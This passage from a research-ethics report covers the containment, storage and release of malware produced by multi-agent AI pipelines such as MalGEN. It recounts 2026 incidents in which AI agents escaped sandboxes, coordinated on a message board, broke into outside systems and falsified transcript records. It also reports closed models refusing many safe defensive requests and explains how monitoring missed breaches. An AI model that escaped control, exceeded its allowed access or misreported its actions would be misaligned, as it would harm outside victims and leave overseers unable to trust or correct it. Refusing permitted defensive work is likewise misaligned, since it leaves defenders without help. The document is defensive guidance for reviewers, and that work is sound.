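AISI found a similar problem in some of its runs, where faulty prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so checking the tasks removes only one cause of rule-breaking.

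A malware testbed is usually best isolated by having no network connection. If the pipeline needs software libraries, the team can copy them in beforehand. If the testbed does have a connection, a reviewer should ask what the test computer can reach, and what those systems can reach in turn, since OpenAI's agents got out through a service with its own internet connection. A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two independent barriers each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both depend on the same configuration file, one mistake in it can disable both, and the chance that both fail may be close to 5%.

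The environment should not contain real login details, even ones that seem to give access only to something minor. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login for installing software, and the agents used it to set up their message board. Invented targets also need checking, and ideally they should use web addresses that the internet's administrators reserve for examples and tests.

Limiting run time and the number of agents reduces the damage when another measure fails. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. During the main attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, so having more agents meant having more attackers. Long runs can be necessary for measuring the strongest models, but there is little reason to allow them in a study of small models that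 write one program each.

Teams need to review their logs as well as store them securely. Anthropic's transcripts recorded its first breach in April, but the company didn't find it until July. Random spot checks would probably have missed it. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 4% chance of including any of them, so a team with many runs needs automatic monitoring.

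The agents may also interfere with the records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, a team should keep a separate record of network traffic that agents can't write to, and compare it with the transcripts.

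A person with the power to stop a run must also be willing to use it. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym evaluation, but they advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 19 July, another alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. The agents gained administrator access to the research cluster in those five and a half hours. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A reviewer should therefore ask how quickly the team would notice a problem as well as how quickly it could respond.

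Someone who didn't build the system should check its isolation. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and one attempt to reach the internet from inside each test environment would probably have revealed it. A connection test would not have been enough for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but didn't know about the flaws its agents found. For agents that capable, the checker has to try to break out of the sandbox, and try again whenever the system changes.

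### How MalGEN compares

Saha and Shukla ran every program in isolated sandboxes without a network connection and reset the sandboxes after each run. For each file, they also recorded the model that wrote it, the settings, the code logs and a digital fingerprint.

These measures address the most likely ways their study could cause harm. Without a network connection, a running program can't reach another organisation's computer. A reset undoes whatever the program changed, so the next run starts clean. OpenAI's accident shows why resets matter. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

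Saha and Shukla don't report other items on the list: whether the sandboxes were on a separate physical computer, whether anybody tested the isolation, who could stop a run, and what happened to the files afterwards. They may have had good arrangements and left them out, but a reviewer can't approve arrangements that the paper doesn't describe. Their statement that everything stayed in isolated sandboxes is also incomplete, because they submitted the programs to VirusTotal.

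MalGEN's small, text-only models couldn't search for a way out, so the 2026 accidents aren't evidence that it ran the same risks. The human errors in those accidents are more relevant, because a university team can also misconfigure a network, misunderstand a contractor or dismiss an alert. A malicious program can spread through an open connection even if a weak model wrote it.

The comparison changes if someone gives the generating agents more freedom.

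| What the agents can do | What can go wrong | What the team has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Write text | Someone runs or copies a file in the wrong place | The finished files |
| Run code and see the results | Unfinished programs damage the scaffold, the logs or other runs | The agents' workspace as well, from the first attempt |
| Use the internet | Agents act against real people and systems | Every outside connection as well, while the test is running |

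Letting agents run their code is the obvious way to help them correct mistakes, but the team can then no longer inspect each program before it runs. It also makes impossible tasks more dangerous. Some of MalGEN's objectives, for example, involved sending data out of a sandbox that had no network. A model that only writes text fails at that step, but a persistent agent with tools might look for a connection.

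With internet access, the agents could also try to deliver the malware they had written. Delivery takes effort and skill that MalGEN's pipeline doesn't supply, and AISI's most serious case was an attempt at delivery. An approval should therefore name the models, tools and connections it covers, and any addition should require a new review.

### Storage, destruction and reporting

After the runs, the files are the main danger. The team should keep them encrypted, on a computer without a general network connection, and in a form that can't be run by an accidental click. It should also keep a short list of the people with access and a register of every copy. The register could be based on the fingerprints that Saha and Shukla recorded, so that the team could check each of the 977 files against its entry.

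Before the first run, the team should set a date for destroying the programs and name someone responsible for doing it. Any copies in backups or saved images of the test computers should be destroyed too. MalGEN's models should give the same output whenever the input is the same, so anyone who keeps the instructions and settings can largely recreate the collection. The team should therefore protect the instructions and settings as carefully as the programs, but it can also destroy the programs early and regenerate a few if a reviewer needs them.

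Inventories are often less complete than they seem. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the accident, but on 29 July they found another version of a model from that family still in use.

The team should also plan in advance how it will report incidents. The plan should define an incident broadly enough to include near misses, such as a missing file or an unexplained attempt to connect out. It should name who will tell the ethics board, the institution's security staff and any outside victims. The team should also save its records before resetting a sandbox, because the reset can destroy evidence from the previous run.

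Victims may not know that anything has happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and it notified them three days after finding the incidents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face did notice the attack, but reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The team that ran the test may be the only one that can trace an accident to its source, so it can't wait for a complaint.

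Outsiders should also investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. In a letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. A university can adopt all three for its own projects without waiting for a law.

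### What changed afterwards

OpenAI is moving risky model-written code into more strongly isolated virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control. It now requires automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down whole groups of evaluations at once.

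AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Internet access now needs a specific justification, and staff will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic plans to monitor more transcripts and check its contractors more rigorously.

The evidence that these changes work is thin, and most of it comes from OpenAI. The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The second result is useful because testers may be able to keep some of those protections while measuring a model's full ability. But OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary,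 and staff already knew about this accident when they improved their methods for detecting such behaviour, so the monitoring may miss a new one.

An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff did not. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure. It would have paused the runs at about 12:33 if applied to the alert of 19 July, more than two hours before the agents began reading the company's stored secrets. However, that alert concerned unusual account activity, and it is unclear whether anybody would have classed it as severe enough for the rule to apply.

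Better-behaved models are another possible protection. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real, and it had already broken into a company's system by then. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison of the models.

AISI's incident report describes planned changes but no results from them. The configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy range concerned the simulated network, not the internet, but it shows that setup mistakes can remain after months of careful preparation. AISI's simulated supply-chain tests are a more promising precedent because the agents had no real systems to attack.

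OpenAI's planned remedies also lack independent confirmation. They were outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar accidents as agents become more capable. This is a serious concern for anyone testing the strongest agents, but a team whose models only write programs can avoid much of the problem by giving the agents no tools and keeping the computers off any network.

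## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

A team that has kept its malware on an isolated computer can still make it available to others through a paper, a code repository or an upload to a scanning service. A multi-agent study has at least six parts that researchers can release separately, so publication involves several decisions.

### What each part is worth

| Part | What a defender can check with it | What an attacker gains | After release |
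|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Whether the figures are consistent and the sample is large enough | A hint about which models do best | Permanent, but there is little to regret |
| Evaluation method | Whether the baseline, controls and scoring were fair | Very little, unless it explains why detectors missed a file | Permanent |
| Task descriptions | Whether the tasks were realistic and possible | Ideas, and a list to give to any model | Permanent, and future models may learn the tasks in training |
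| Generated samples | Whether the files work and which products detect them | A finished program, if it works | Copies survive but lose value as detectors learn to recognise them |
| Prompts | Whether the pipeline and the baseline got equal help | Much of the pipeline's design, for use with any model | Copies survive and may gain value |
| Working pipeline | Whether the results can be repeated | New programs on demand | Copies survive and may gain value |

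Researchers can't reliably undo any of these releases. In the first version of the MalGEN paper, for example, Saha and Shukla printed three malicious objectives with the sub-tasks for each. That version is still in circulation, so readers can find these details even if a later version omits them.

The last column matters most for the samples and the pipeline. Samples become less useful to attackers once antivirus companies know them, but a pipeline may become more useful as models improve. Withholding the samples therefore protects very little if the pipeline that made them is published.

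Most teams could publish far more of the material at the safe end of the table. For MalGEN, one large results table, without any code, could settle many of the doubts raised in the earlier sections. It would have a row for each of the 1,920 settings, giving the model, the operating system and a broad category of objective. Each row would also record whether the model refused, whether the build succeeded, whether the program did its job and how many engines flagged it. Readers could then see whether the 447 undetected programs worked as well as the others, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

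### How much work a release saves an attacker

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about an attacker's gain. It contains 430 tasks built from known software flaws, each divided into three requests: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. Three security experts scored every proof of concept by how much work would remain before someone could do harm with it. A proof of concept at level 1 might only crash the program, while one at level 4 already achieves the unauthorised result or would after a trivial change.

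The researchers tested the scale by asking two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept.

| Level of the proof of concept | Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without and with it | MiMo V2.6 Pro, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 14, then 17 | 11, then 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 15, then 26 | 21, then 26 |

Both models also needed far fewer tokens when they had the proof of concept. The level 4 results are less impressive than they look, because a level 4 proof of concept is nearly an exploit by definition. At level 3, DeepSeek's rise from 14 to 17 could easily be chance. Still, the scale suits release decisions because it focuses on what a person with a given level of skill would still have to do.

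The experts often disagreed about the answer. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. In 17.6% of cases, one expert's score counted as safe and the other's as risky, using the researchers' dividing line between levels 2 and 3. One reviewer's judgement of "low risk" is therefore a weak basis for a release decision, and a board should ask at least two people to score each part separately before they confer.

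### Three release decisions

MalGEN's ethics statement prohibits offensive use, but Saha and Shukla don't name a licence, vetting procedure or other means of enforcing this. A licence could be enforced only against people who can be identified and sued. A signed agreement with each recipient would be stronger, and a team that kept the pipeline on its own server could log every use and cut off anyone who broke the rules. The criminal law on supplying attack tools applies regardless, but prosecutors have to find the offender first. Apart from the law, the effective methods all require the team to control who has a copy.

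The team may still have that control. The later version of the paper doesn't say whether code or data are available, and there appears to be no public repository. If there is none, the public is protected because the pipeline hasn't been released, and the prohibition adds little. But in the first version, Saha and Shukla said they planned to publish a dataset of generated programs with ATT&CK labels, and gave the lack of publicly available frameworks as a reason for building MalGEN. Anyone reviewing a follow-up study should ask whether those plans still stand.

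The first version also lists design safeguards, but they are weaker than they sound. MalGEN writes only in Python, which Saha and Shukla describe as easy to inspect and to run in a sandbox, but its last component packages the code into an executable that runs on computers without Python. They also say MalGEN deliberately avoids highly destructive behaviour such as ransomware, yet they describe one of the ten samples in the same paper as ransomware. A filter to block destructive code was still future work.

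ORBIT, the framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits anyone to use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Hagag and colleagues identify dual use as the main risk and argue that two features of the design "bound" it, which is a weaker claim than saying the risk is low. The first is that ORBIT's attacks belong to types already described in the literature. The second is that they work through the way agents are connected, so they transfer only to systems with a similar structure.

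Each reason is partly right. A known type of attack adds no new idea, but a working implementation saves the labour of building one, and Hagag and colleagues present saved labour as ORBIT's main benefit to defenders. They argue that ORBIT still favours defence because users can test a new defence by editing a configuration file, whereas they have to program a new attack. But they also explain that adding either takes only a short piece of code, so the advantage is smaller than they suggest.

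The second reason applies well to attacks on someone else's agents, such as planting a compromised agent in a company's system. It doesn't cover misuse, where the user owns the whole team and can arrange it as they like. One example is the coordinated team that completed more harmful browser tasks than a single agent.

Hagag and colleagues also state that ORBIT adds no new harmful tasks. That seems accurate, but the release does include new specifications for attacks by compromised and colluding agents. It leaves out the 160 malware tasks of RedCode-Gen, which users download from the original source. This is for copyright reasons, as the original licence forbids commercial use, so it shouldn't count as a safety measure. On balance, publishing looks defensible because ORBIT is mainly used to compare defences, which many small groups need to do, and the release contains no collection of finished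 malware.

Saebo and colleagues published CyberDualEval's code in a public repository, for lawful and authorised safety research only. The release includes documentation, restrictions on use and warnings against unauthorised testing, but the paper describes no vetting, so these restrictions have the same weakness as MalGEN's prohibition. The researchers also point out that they release no trained model and no system for automating attacks, which was easy to promise because the study evaluates other people's models.

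A better argument for the release is that the flaws were already public. For example, 135 of the 430 tasks come from Exploit-DB, an open collection of exploits. An attacker can get those more easily there than from a benchmark.

Saebo and colleagues think malicious actors are unlikely to use the benchmark to practise or to test ways round a model's safeguards. Yet they suggest that other researchers use it to develop and evaluate such methods, so they evidently think it suits that purpose. The answers for scoring explanations of flaws are private, which also keeps future models from learning them. A reviewer should check that the reference exploits are private too, because they would be among the most dangerous items on the researchers' own scale.

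### Uploading a file is a form of release

Researchers can also release malware by accident when they test it on VirusTotal. The service forwards missed malware to antivirus companies and lets some paying customers search for and download files that other people have uploaded. Most of these recipients are defenders, so an upload is much safer than a public download link, but the team can't choose who gets the sample or take it back. The team should read the service's current terms before the first upload and record each upload as a release.

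MalGEN shows how uploading samples to VirusTotal can undermine other precautions. Saha and Shukla uploaded theirs, and the first version of the paper lists the samples' digital fingerprints. Defenders can use the fingerprints to check whether one of the files has turned up on a network, but the fingerprints also make the files easier to find for any VirusTotal customer with download rights. Many people may therefore have access to the samples even though the team never published them.

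Antivirus products on a test computer can also share samples, since many automatically send suspicious files to their makers. Disconnecting the computer prevents this, but it also disables any detection that relies on the maker's servers. A team that tests offline to keep its samples private may therefore underestimate how well the product protects ordinary customers.

When nobody knows where an upload came from, a research prototype can be mistaken for a new threat, as PromptLock was. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which used a language model to write its code while running. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that the program was a prototype made by doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University. They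 had built it for their study "Ransomware 3.0" to show that language models could carry out complete attacks for someone who can't program.

The team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains. CyberScoop reports that all ESET knew about its origin was that the uploader was in the United States.

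Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged the program. iTnews writes that ESET took it for functional ransomware made by criminals. But ESET's announcement already called PromptLock a proof of concept, though it added that the threat was "very real". Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) notes that ESET's researchers had not seen it in any attack. ESET was largely right about how finished the program was, but it didn't know who had made it or why. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ESET later published a correction linking the program to the university's study.

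The consequences were mild. Defenders spent time on a threat that didn't exist, and the idea that criminals had AI-powered ransomware could spread for a few days. The prototype doesn't work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. If another team uploaded a fully working program in the same way, the service's customers would receive real malware without explanation.

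A label inside the program could influence the antivirus engines and spoil the test. The team can instead register the file's fingerprint with its university's security office before the upload, then add a public comment to the file's VirusTotal entry once it has the results. If an antivirus company finds the file in the meantime and asks the university about it, somebody there will recognise it.

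### Attackers and published security tools

HexStrike AI, an openly published framework for penetration testing, is a common example of attackers adopting a tool meant for defenders. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (September 2025) described it as a "brain" that can direct more than 150 specialised agents. Within hours of the framework's release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws and claiming that it greatly reduced the time an exploit takes.

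The published evidence for this was mostly online discussion. According to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Check Point's Amit Weigman posted screenshots of alleged attackers discussing the framework. Forum users have reasons to exaggerate, such as selling something or impressing others, and a screenshot of their claims doesn't identify a victim.

The claims became firmer as others repeated them. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, treats exploitation as already occurring and classes the case as an incident, meaning that harm has happened. A later summary by Check Point Research is more cautious about use, saying only that attackers "quickly tried to repurpose" the framework, but it presents as fact the attackers' claim that exploitation time fell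 from days to minutes. The OECD entry also counts more than 150 tools where Check Point counted agents, which matters to anyone citing HexStrike AI as a multi-agent system.

Attackers may well have used HexStrike AI successfully, but a reviewer should keep three levels of evidence apart:

- Talk: someone writes that they have used a tool or intend to.
- Attempted use: a defender's records show the tool at work against a target.
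- Confirmed success: an investigator can connect the tool to a system that attackers broke into.

The 2026 break-ins that Unit 42 and Amazon traced to openly published frameworks (see the section on field evidence) reach the third level. A team therefore can't dismiss the possibility that attackers will use a published agent framework as speculative.

It is harder to tell how much publication added to these attacks. Without the published framework, the groups might have used a different one or written a simple one themselves. Defenders can also study a published tool to learn what traces it leaves. Penetration-testing frameworks have many legitimate users, because organisations need to test their own systems. A malware generator has far fewer, mostly researchers and antivirus companies, so restricting access to it inconveniences fewer people.

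The HexStrike AI case also shows that a team shouldn't plan to publish a tool and withdraw it if problems appear. If interest really began within hours, the people the team most worries about may have copies before anyone reports a problem.

### Structured access

Structured access means giving a tool or result only to vetted people, under conditions, instead of publishing it. For a malware testbed, the vetting should establish who the applicants are, which question they want to answer and where they will keep the files. Recipients should have to agree not to share anything they receive and to delete it by a set date.

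The list of recipients should be short, because every additional copy is another chance of a leak. If each of n recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^n

That is about 10% for five recipients and 64% for fifty. The 2% is invented, but the effect of adding people doesn't depend on the exact figure. Where possible, the team can avoid making copies. Someone who wants to test a new detector can send it to the team, which runs it on the stored samples and returns the results.

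Antivirus companies are the recipients most able to turn samples into protection. The team should offer the files to several companies at once, so that none gets a commercial advantage, and include harmless programs from the same pipeline. Without the harmless programs, a company might flag everything the same packaging tool produces, which would raise its detection rate but harm ordinary Python developers who use that tool.

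Delaying publication helps only if something changes in the meantime. A three-month delay gives antivirus companies time to study a set of samples, which makes those samples less dangerous. It helps much less with a pipeline, which can produce new samples. Open models may also improve during the delay, which could make the pipeline more useful to an attacker than it was at the start.

AI companies use structured access for their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Anthropic had earlier released Claude Mythos Preview only as a restricted research preview. Saebo and colleagues point out that OpenAI soon afterwards gave ordinary users GPT-5.5, whose cyber abilities were about as good. One company's restriction may therefore be effective only until a competitor releases a similar model. Restricting access can still be worthwhile because defenders with early access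 can repair flaws in the meantime, but a university shouldn't expect it to keep a capability rare for long.

### Objections to restricted access

Critics of structured access reasonably argue that science depends on repeating experiments, which requires the materials, but not everyone needs to have them. An independent team could repeat part of the study on the original team's computers and publish what it found, including any disagreement. The harmless half of the experiment can be completely open, so that anyone can test whether dividing the work helps with programming. Some errors may still be missed, because a supervised visitor is less likely than a stranger with a full copy to find one that nobody suspected.

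Restricted access also tends to favour large institutions. A well-known university can show an ethics approval and a secure laboratory within days, while an independent researcher or a small company in a poorer country may have neither. The team can judge applicants by their plan and precautions instead of their affiliation, publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and let another body hear appeals. It helps applicants most by running detectors on their behalf, because they then need no secure laboratory. Applying still takes effort, which is one more reason to restrict only the dangerous parts.

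Dependence on companies is already a practical problem. Saebo and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face was responding to the July 2026 attack, agents from the leading companies refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models on its own computers. In the researchers' own tests, five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, as well as between 28% and 62% of the requests that the researchers counted as safe.

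The lower of those figures belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw. Nearly all the other "safe" requests it refused were for the 157 lower-risk proofs of concept, which count as safe because of where the researchers drew the line. A defender can therefore get plenty of help from Astra with analysis, but none with reproducing a flaw.

Company filters accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, including cases where the service switched to another model. This is encouraging for access programmes, because a company can relax a filter for vetted defenders without retraining the model. When the researchers added a few unverified sentences about the user's purpose, one model refused more of the safe requests and another refused fewer of the risky ones. An access programme can check who is asking before an emergency begins, which a filter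 can't do.

A defender should still keep a model that no company can switch off. The three open-weight models in the study rarely refused, and they succeeded on 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Attackers can therefore also use them without depending on a company.

### A decision for one study

Suppose a university team has compared a multi-agent pipeline with an equal-budget single agent, using small open models and equal numbers of malicious and harmless objectives. The team now has 96 malicious programs that work in a sandbox, and each of three installed antivirus products missed between 20 and 45 of them. The pipeline succeeded in 50% of attempts at the malicious objectives, while a public framework for ordinary programming, running on the same models, succeeded in 35%.

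The team should publish the aggregate results in full, with one row for each attempt and only a broad category for each malicious objective. The rows would show which small models did best, but anyone with a computer can find that out by trying them. Naming the three antivirus products could help an attacker choose victims, but it could also help customers choose better protection, so the team sends each company its own results first and publishes the names after three months.

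The team can also publish its evaluation method, including the scoring rules, the token budgets and how it made its harmless controls. Any analysis of why particular files went undetected should go to the antivirus companies and be left out of the publication.

The team publishes all of the harmless task descriptions and describes a few of the malicious ones in general terms. Two outside reviewers read the complete malicious list and report whether the tasks were realistic and possible. Withholding that list from publication also keeps the malicious tasks out of future models' training data, so the team can reuse them.

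None of the 96 samples should be public. The team offers them, along with harmless programs from the same pipeline, to several antivirus companies on equal terms, and runs other researchers' detectors on them on request. It doesn't upload them to a scanning service, because results from installed products are better evidence and uploading would share the files with recipients the team can't choose. It destroys the files after the agreed tests, on the date set in its protocol.

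The prompts for harmless objectives can be published, so readers can check whether the single agent got equally detailed instructions. The prompts for malicious objectives stay private. The two outside reviewers compare both sets and report any difference that might have made the models more or less likely to help.

The pipeline is the hardest item to decide on, because the same software coordinates the agents for both harmless and malicious objectives. Publishing it with only the harmless prompts would still give away most of its 15-point advantage over the public framework, unless that advantage comes from the malicious prompts. The team can test this by running the pipeline on the malicious objectives with prompts that follow the harmless set as closely as possible. If the success rate stays at 48%, the advantage comes from the software, and the team should withhold it and let an independent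 group repeat the experiment on site. If the rate drops to 36%, the software adds almost nothing to what is already public, and the team could release it with the harmless prompts. The comparison is worth repeating after a year, since public frameworks may have caught up by then.
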